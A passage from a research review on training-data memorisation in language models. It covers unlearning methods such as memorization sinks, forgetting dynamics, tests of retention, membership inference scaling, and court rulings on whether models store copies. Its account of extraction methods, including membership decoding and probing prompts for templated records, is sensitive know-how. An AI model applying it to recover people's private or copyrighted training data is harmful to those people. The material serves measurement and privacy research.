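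The decline in the Hubble models may be consistent with the lack of any trend in Duan and colleagues' results. Most of the texts that Duan and colleagues followed were never memorised, so an average over all of them would hardly show a decline. Rapid forgetting may also have happened before their first measurement. Duan and colleagues' noise test could show whether the early Hubble texts are gone or only hidden, but Wei and colleagues do not report such a test.

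### Memorised text and general ability

Trying to remove a text from a model is another way to find out how the model stores it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 short children's stories that occurred once and 100 that occurred 128 times. In a second version of the data, they attached sequences of random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. After training, they used two standard methods to find the neurons most responsible for the memorised sequences and switched these neurons off.

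With both methods, removing the natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random sequences did. One method was highly effective at removing the random sequences but much less effective at removing the stories. During training, the loss on repeated stories had fallen together with the loss on new ones. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the model used the same components for memorising natural text and for general language ability. They also prove, for a simple linear network and under certain assumptions, that gradient descent is biased towards reusing general features for memorising, because this requires smaller weights than storing the text separately.

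Forcing the model to separate memorized stories from general patterns did not solve the problem. When repeated stories could change only one set of neurons and all other stories only another, the model learned general patterns less well. Switching off the first set still harmed the rest of the model, which had come to depend on it during training.

Ghosal and colleagues instead give each text a fixed selection of extra neurons, called memorization sinks, that are active whenever the model trains on that text. All texts also train a larger set of shared neurons. When a story is repeated in training, the texts between its copies overwrite its details in the shared neurons but disturb its sinks less. The story's details therefore build up in the sinks, which developers can switch off after training.

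This removed much, but not all, of the memorisation. In the small models, switching off the sinks raised the loss on repeated stories to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. The loss on new stories was about the same as after ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method requires developers to recognise copies of the same text during training, though it tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether determined attackers could still extract the texts.

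Wei and colleagues found a similar problem in the larger Hubble model. They tried three methods for removing half of the texts with 256 copies while keeping the other half. Every method also made the model worse on the texts meant to be kept and on similar texts that were not in its training data.

However, memorised text and general ability do not seem to overlap completely. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) separates directions in the weights by how sharply the loss curves along them. High-curvature directions mainly supported structure that many examples share, while low-curvature directions mainly supported recitation. Removing the low-curvature directions strongly reduced recitation, and the language models still produced coherent text. The method did not need a list of the texts to remove. As with switching off neurons, the result shows that the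 model no longer recites a text, but information about the text may remain.

### Training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, describe training as lossy compression, which keeps what is useful for a purpose and discards the rest, as an MP3 file leaves out sounds that people can't hear. Let X be the input tokens, Z the model's internal representation of them, and Y the tokens that follow. Conklin and colleagues estimate I(X; Z), how much information Z keeps about the input, and I(Y; Z), how much it has about what follows. By their measure, compression is optimal when the two are equal, which means that Z keeps nothing about the input that doesn't help with prediction.

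In the 7-billion-parameter model of OLMo2, a family of open models, the information about the following tokens rose first during training. Later, the information about the input fell, and the representation moved closer to the optimum. The 1-billion-parameter model did not compress in this way and instead moved slowly away from the optimum. Across 47 models, those closer to the optimum tended to score higher on a set of standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

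This forgetting is the loss of information about an input as it passes through the model. The measurements used 10,000 samples of web text, and it did not matter whether the model had trained on them. A representation might discard the difference between two synonyms while the parameters still held a phone number from one training document. The phone number would affect the measurement only if it changed how the model represented the samples. The estimates depend on the samples and on an approximation that sorts representations by their direction, so they are useful for comparing models but not for counting the bits in one.

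The parameters must also discard most of a large training set, but I(X; Z) does not show which training texts the model has forgotten. The OLMo2 model with a billion parameters failed to compress its inputs, while Hubble models of the same size forgot texts from early in training. The two families differ in other ways, but the theory does not require input compression and the forgetting of training texts to occur together.

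### Whether distinctive data last longer

A linear model gives a simple reason to expect distinctive data to last. Suppose the prediction for an input x is w·x, and the model takes a training step on another input x′ with error e. The step changes w by ηe x′, so it changes the prediction for x by

ηe (x′·x)

If x′ is at right angles to x, training on x′ does not change the prediction for x. If the inputs are similar but have different labels, training on x′ can overwrite what the model has learned about x. Ghosal and colleagues likewise prove, in a simplified setting, that how much a model forgets an example depends on how many steps it takes on other examples and how similar they are to the original one.

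In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on half of a data set until it fitted every example, then continued training it on the other half and recorded when it began to misclassify examples from the first. The classifier forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. It learned photographs more slowly than simple handwritten digits, but did not forget them any faster.

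The linear argument may explain why a network forgets mislabelled examples faster than rare ones, though both are unusual. A ship labelled as a frog resembles many ships in the second half, and their correct labels overwrite the wrong one. A rare kind of animal has few similar images that could overwrite its label. However, when Maini and colleagues varied the number of examples per subgroup from 500 down to 32, subgroup size was only weakly related to how long the network remembered an example. Their theory for linear models also predicts that networks forget rare examples if training continues long enough. These findings all concern labels, and a network might remember an example's content for a longer or shorter time than its label.

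For language models, the evidence is indirect. The rare texts in Pythia had little conflict with other data, but so did texts the model had not memorised. Duan and colleagues followed only texts that were hard to compress, with no simpler texts for comparison. Ghosal and colleagues compared random and natural sequences, but they tested deliberate removal, and random sequences that are easy to remove deliberately could still survive ordinary training for a long time. Speicher and colleagues' models gradually forgot random strings as they learned new ones, so randomness alone does not make a text permanent. However, those strings all used the same 26 letters, so they were not very distinct from each other.

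In the Hubble data, popular and unpopular books were memorised to a similar degree, with only small differences in the larger model. Unpopular books presumably have less related text elsewhere in the corpus, but this comparison measured memorisation at the end of training, not how quickly it faded. The published forgetting curves cover only Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences, all with 256 copies.

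None of these experiments varied distinctiveness alone and then measured how long a language model kept the text. An experiment could do this by inserting texts with the same number of random digits, some in surroundings that closely resemble other training texts and others in surroundings that differ from all of them. The model would first have to learn both kinds equally well, so that faster learning could not be mistaken for slower forgetting. The experimenters would then continue training without these texts and track the code length of the digits. Adding noise to the parameters at the end could help show whether the model still stored digits it no longer produced.

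## What tests of retention measure

A language model can give every token of a training text a fairly high probability without ever producing the text, so whether it seems to have kept the text depends on the test. Researchers mainly use four tests, which require different access to the model and support different conclusions.

| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
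|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A prompt, usually the beginning of the text, and the model's output | The model can produce the text from this prompt, by recalling it or by guessing | Another prompt, or another way of choosing tokens, might produce the text |
| Membership inference | The whole text, the model's probabilities for it, and unseen texts for comparison | The model's predictions for the text look more like those for training texts than for unseen ones | The model may have trained on the text but kept too little for this test to detect |
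| Counterfactual memorisation | Models trained with the text and models trained without it | Training on the text improves how well models predict it | Copies elsewhere in the data may have the same effect, and one model may differ from the average |
| Code-length savings | The whole text and its probabilities under the model and a reference model | The model has information about the text that the reference model lacks | The reference model may have stored the text too, or poor predictions for some words may hide a stored detail |

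### One text under four tests

Suppose a training text has 50 tokens. The trained model gives each token a probability of 0.4, and a reference model gives each a probability of 0.05. The two code lengths are

50 × log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 66 bits and 50 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 216 bits

The trained model therefore saves 150 bits, which is the text's unintended memorisation. It makes the text about 10⁴⁵ times more probable than the reference model does. Yet the chance of getting the exact text by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, is

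0.4⁵⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰

Someone who drew a million samples per second would wait about 2.5 million years, on average, for an exact copy.

*LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) describes a definition that allows for repeated attempts, under which a text is (n, p)-extractable if n samples include an exact copy with probability p. The table shows how many samples give a 50% chance of a copy as the model's probability for each token rises and the reference model's probability stays at 0.05.

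| Probability per token | Bits saved | Chance that one sample is exact | Samples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 150 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.7 | 190 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 39 million |
| 0.9 | 208 | 0.5% | 134 |
| 0.986 | 215 | 49% | 2 |

A model can thus save most of the available bits and still be extremely unlikely to produce the text by sampling. Nearly all the increase in extractability comes from saving the last 65 bits.

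Most extraction tests don't sample but use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The result then depends on how probable the other tokens are. Greedy decoding produces the whole text every time if no alternative has a probability above 0.4 at any position, but it fails if an alternative has a probability of 0.45 at just one position, even though the code length is still 66 bits.

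Membership inference is easier for this text because the tester already has all of it. The model encodes it in 1.3 bits per token. If similar unseen texts take about 4.3 bits per token, the tester can be fairly sure the model trained on this one. But the answer is yes or no, so the tester learns at most one bit and nothing new about the content.

Counterfactual memorisation shows how much of the saving comes from this particular text:

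counterfactual memorisation of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The score can be accuracy, probability or negative code length. If models trained without the text also give its tokens a probability of 0.05, the full 150 bits come from training on the text. If those models give the tokens a probability of 0.3, perhaps because near-copies remain in their training data, training on the text saves only about 21 bits.

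Morris and colleagues describe the counterfactual measure as a version of their own measure that uses another model of the same family as the reference. But the counterfactual measure usually averages over many training runs, so it describes a training procedure rather than one released model. It also takes a lot of compute for large models. The Hubble experiments needed less compute because they compared texts instead of models. They randomly left some texts out of the training data, then compared how well the same model predicted those texts and the ones it was trained on. This gives an average effect for groups of texts, but not a score for each text.

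### Membership without extraction

Morris and colleagues compared membership inference and extraction in models they trained on 64-token sequences of web text. Their membership test classified a sequence as training data if the model's loss on it was below a cutoff. The unseen sequences came from the same collection as the training data, so the test could not succeed by detecting a difference in date or topic. To test extraction, they used greedy decoding with prompts of various lengths and counted only exact copies.

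They scored the membership test by F1, which combines the share of flagged sequences that were training data with the share of training sequences that the test flagged. A perfect test scores 1. When half of the sequences are training data, flipping a coin scores 0.5 and flagging every sequence scores 0.67, so a score slightly above 0.5 is little evidence that the test can identify training data.

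In some cases, the membership test reached an F1 of 0.97 for a model from which the experimenters could not extract any continuation, given the first 32 tokens. This can happen because membership inference adds up evidence from the whole sequence, whereas extraction fails if the model ranks the right token second even once. A saving of half a bit per token comes to 32 bits over 64 tokens, which can be enough to distinguish a training sequence.

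The membership score was higher than the extraction rate in every model. That comparison favours membership inference, since guessing gives an F1 of 0.5 but rarely produces an exact continuation. The case with a membership F1 of 0.97 and no extraction is stronger evidence that the tests detect different things.

Models trained on the smallest sets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell and then levelled off at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 unseen sequences. The models could complete some of these unseen sequences because they were predictable. Morris and colleagues conclude that all successful extraction from their large training sets was due to generalisation.

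The comparison supports this conclusion for a training set as a whole. If a model completed 2.0% of its training sequences and 1.9% of unseen ones, training on those particular sequences would explain only about 0.1 percentage points of the 2.0%. The comparison would not show which completions were recalled, and a few memorised sequences could easily go unnoticed in a large sample.

The result also depends on careful removal of duplicates. Cutting documents into pieces of 64 tokens made some sequences identical, and Morris and colleagues removed these duplicates too, which would otherwise have been 1–2% of the data. Ordinary training data contain many repeated texts, which models are more likely to memorise, so the extraction rate for a typical large model may stay above the rate for unseen text.

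### A scaling law for the average example

Morris and colleagues used their experiments to predict how well the membership test would work for other combinations of model and data set. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve:

F1 = ½ × [1 + c₁ σ(c₂ (|D| / capacity + c₃))]

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The fitted constants are c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. The paper prints the ratio inverted, as capacity divided by |D|, which seems to be a mistake. With these constants, the printed version would give an F1 of about 1 for an infinitely large training set, but Morris and colleagues state that the score should fall to 0.5. With |D| divided by capacity, the formula behaves as they describe and closely matches the relative sizes of the training sets they calculated from it.

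To test the law, they trained two larger models on training sets chosen to give scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The table converts the sizes of these sets into tokens per parameter, assuming 64 tokens per sequence.

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
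| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The law predicted the general decline well, including for a model far larger than those used to fit it. But in the middle of the range it overestimated the score by about 9 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger, so the paper's statement that predictions are generally within 1.5 points is too favourable.

Modern language models train on far more text for their size. Morris and colleagues put the ratio at 100 tokens per parameter or more, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. The law predicts that the test would score 0.5 at such ratios, no better than chance.

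This prediction applies to the average example. A test can fail on a random sample of the training data and still reliably identify the texts a model has memorised most, such as those repeated many times in the data or the Japanese sequence that one model could reproduce from a single token.

The prediction also applies only to a test that uses the same loss cutoff for every text. Suppose a model needs 0.5 bits per token to encode a standard software licence, whether or not it trained on that copy. For a Japanese passage, it needs 6 bits per token without training on it and 3 with training. A cutoff of 2 bits would classify the licence as training data and the passage as unseen, whether or not the model trained on them, even though training changes only the number of bits needed for the passage. Tests that compare the model with a reference model, or with many models trained with and without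 the text, can correct for such differences between texts.

Capacity also limits these better tests, but less tightly. If a model stores at most 3.6 bits per parameter and trains on 1,900 tokens per parameter, it can keep an average of only 0.12 bits about each sequence of 64 tokens. Deciding with certainty whether a sequence was in the training data takes one bit when both answers are equally likely. With 0.12 bits, even the best possible test could be right about at most 70% of sequences on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The limit disappears for longer texts. The model could keep about 1.9 bits on average about a document of 1,000 tokens, which is more than enough in principle to settle whether it was in the training data. A practical test might not be able to use this information, because it may be spread over the parameters in a way that nobody knows how to read.

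### Partly memorised text

A greedy decoding test gives the same result whether one token of a continuation is wrong or all of them are. Chen and Shokri separate these cases by counting errors. They give the model the true text up to each position and check whether the true next token is its most probable prediction. They call a continuation that fails this check at k of its n positions a k/n-correction. If k = 0, greedy decoding reproduces the text exactly.

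One study tested Pythia models on 7,000 training texts, 1,000 from each of seven sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. It counted each model's errors on the last ten tokens of each text, which came after more than 100 other tokens. The model with 6.9 billion parameters made no errors on 10.5% of the texts, one error on 8.2% and two on 10.6%. Larger models made fewer errors.

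Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% of texts, those with at least one error, as partly memorised. These include the one text in 1,000 for which the model got all ten tokens wrong. Their data do not show partial memorisation, because the error counts are not compared with those for unseen text. A language model can often predict the next word of a text it has never seen, especially after 100 tokens of context. On average, the model got about six of the ten tokens right, which could be mostly ordinary skill at predicting language.

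The exact copies need a baseline too. The model continued more than 40% of the texts from GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, without error, and these continuations made up over half of all the exact copies in the sample. Code has a strict format and often repeats names, so the model may have inferred many of them from the prompt.

Chen and Shokri also developed a method for recovering texts that greedy decoding misses. At each step, it takes the 20 tokens to which the model gives the highest probabilities and scores each one by

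score = 2p / (1.5q + 0.5)

where p is the token's probability under the model and q its probability under a small reference model. The method, which they call membership decoding, then chooses the token with the highest score. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.45 and the true next word, "Leeds", a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding chooses "the". If the reference model gives "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Leeds" only 0.01, the scores are 0.72 and 1.55, so membership decoding chooses "Leeds".

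The constant 0.5 in the formula is important. With the simple ratio p/q, a token with probability 0.002 under the model and 0.000001 under the reference would score 2,000, compared with 40 for "Leeds". This probably explains why the simple ratio recovered almost no texts in the experiments, even those that greedy decoding reproduced exactly.

With the 6.9-billion-parameter model as the target and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model as the reference, membership decoding recovered an average of 9.1% of the texts in which greedy decoding made one error and 0.2% of those in which it made two. But membership decoding recovered only 87.1% of the texts that greedy decoding got right, and introduced errors into the rest. By these averages, it would lose more texts than it gained, so it is more useful as an addition to greedy decoding than as a replacement.

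The success rate for texts with one error hardly depended on the length of the continuation. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it was 6.6% for 10 tokens and 6.0% for 50. Neither drawing ten samples nor using a search that keeps several candidate continuations at once did significantly better than membership decoding.

These experiments show that another method can recover a text when greedy extraction fails. Latent memories, which reappeared when experimenters added noise to a model's parameters, support the same conclusion. However, Chen and Shokri did not measure how often membership decoding completes texts outside the training data, so it is unclear how many of the recovered texts the model had stored and how many it could have predicted without training on them.

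### Exact copies that are guesses

Conversely, extraction can succeed because a text is easy to guess. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2026) studies training texts for which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. It classifies such a text as a guess if it continues a repeating or counting pattern, or if at least half of the continuation overlaps with the prompt by one of two standard measures. It classifies all other exact copies as recalled.

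One example of a guess is a series of drawing commands in which only the numbers change from line to line. Another is a list of software components with nearly identical names. An example of recall is a passage from a news article about a plane crash, which had 783 copies in the training data.

To test whether this division reflects a difference in how the models work, Dentan and colleagues trained image classifiers to distinguish guessed, recalled and non-memorised texts using the models' attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The classifiers reached an F1 of at least 0.89 for each group. With Prashanth and colleagues' categories, which also take the number of copies into account, the lowest F1 for any group was 0.65.

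For guessed texts, the most informative attention was in the lower layers, which linked parts of the continuation to similar parts of the prompt. For recalled texts, it was in the highest layers and mostly linked each token to the few before it. This may limit Stoehr and colleagues' finding about the early-layer head that attends to rare words. Dentan and colleagues report that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' study were computer code, and they suspect the head's role is specific to text that is easy to guess.

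The classifiers' high scores do not fully validate the division. Dentan and colleagues define a guess largely by overlap between prompt and continuation, and attention often links repeated words. The classifiers could therefore have detected the repetition, whether or not the model had also stored the text. A text that a model could guess may still be stored in its parameters, so calling it a guess means only that the model's exact copy is poor evidence of storage.

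Dentan and colleagues also argue that models may not really memorise texts that occur only a few times. Their classifiers often confused these texts with those in the other groups, and many of the texts followed templates. But a model could store a text without showing a distinctive attention pattern. The study covers only models from the Pythia family and leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the stored information in some theoretical constructions and some of the capacity experiments. Dentan and colleagues report that a "significant proportion" of extractable texts are guesses but do not give a percentage.

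### Choosing prompts and baselines

A prompt can test whether a model has stored a text only if the prompt identifies that text. Suppose 100,000 medical records share a template and differ only in a patient number and five random digits. A prompt without the patient number doesn't specify which record's digits to produce, so a model could fail the test even if it had stored every record.

A tester often doesn't know which token a model uses to identify a text, and the token can differ between models. Testing several sections of the text, with prompts of different lengths, makes it less likely that a failure is due to a missing cue. Changing one token at a time can show which cue matters. If replacing one patient number with another makes the model output the digits from the other patient's record, the model has stored a link between the patient number and those digits. If the output stays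 the same, the model may simply be producing digits that are common in such records.

A prompt can also contain too much information about the text being tested. Morris and colleagues note that people can get language models to output almost any string, for example by asking a model to repeat a word 1,000 times. The same problem arises when testers use a computer to search for a prompt that produces the text. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 312 bits, more than the 216 bits needed to encode the whole text with the reference model in the 50-token example. In principle, such a prompt could specify the text completely, and an exact copy would then show nothing about the parameters. Testers can avoid this by using the beginning of the text as the prompt, provided that the continuation doesn't repeat it. They can also require the prompt to be much shorter than the text,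 but even a short prompt can describe a repetitive text.

The right baseline depends on the template. A model that has learned only the template can predict most of a medical record, so the test should score only the digits. If the model produces the correct digits for one record chosen in advance, that is strong evidence of storage, but a tester who tries all 100,000 records should expect about one correct guess by chance.

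The tester can learn more by ranking all 100,000 possible digit strings by the probability the model gives them after the prompt. If the true string comes first, the ranking narrows the possibilities by the full 16.6 bits. If it comes 100th, greedy decoding does not produce it, but the ranking still narrows the possibilities by about 10 bits. One high rank can be a coincidence, so the test should cover many records, as well as some that the model did not train on, whose true strings should rank at random.

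Details in real records are rarely random. Most birth years fall within a century, and a street name gives information about the city. With a baseline that assumes all values are equally likely, general knowledge of these patterns would count as memorisation. Records the model was not trained on give a better baseline if they share the template, period and source of the training records.

Comparison with unseen text is also useful for ordinary prose. Removing texts whose continuations overlap with the prompt excludes simple copying and patterns, but not continuations that are predictable for other reasons. A model may complete a standard legal phrase because it was trained on thousands of other contracts containing it, even if no part of the phrase occurs in the prompt. Measuring the extraction rate on unseen contracts, with the same prompt length and decoding method, would show how often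 this happens.

### Stored training data in court

Two judgments from November 2025 reached different conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised nine song lyrics, and that storing them in the parameters was a reproduction under copyright law. The court inferred this from extraction, because simple prompts produced lyrics too long and complex to appear by chance. It ruled similarly in a 2026 case against Suno, an AI music company. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works imperfectly. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not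 an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The judge wrote that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. But the law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty had not claimed that it did, so the judgment is weak evidence about what an extraction test would have found. Getty argued instead that a model can be an "infringing copy" without storing a copy of the work. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of this term, and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.
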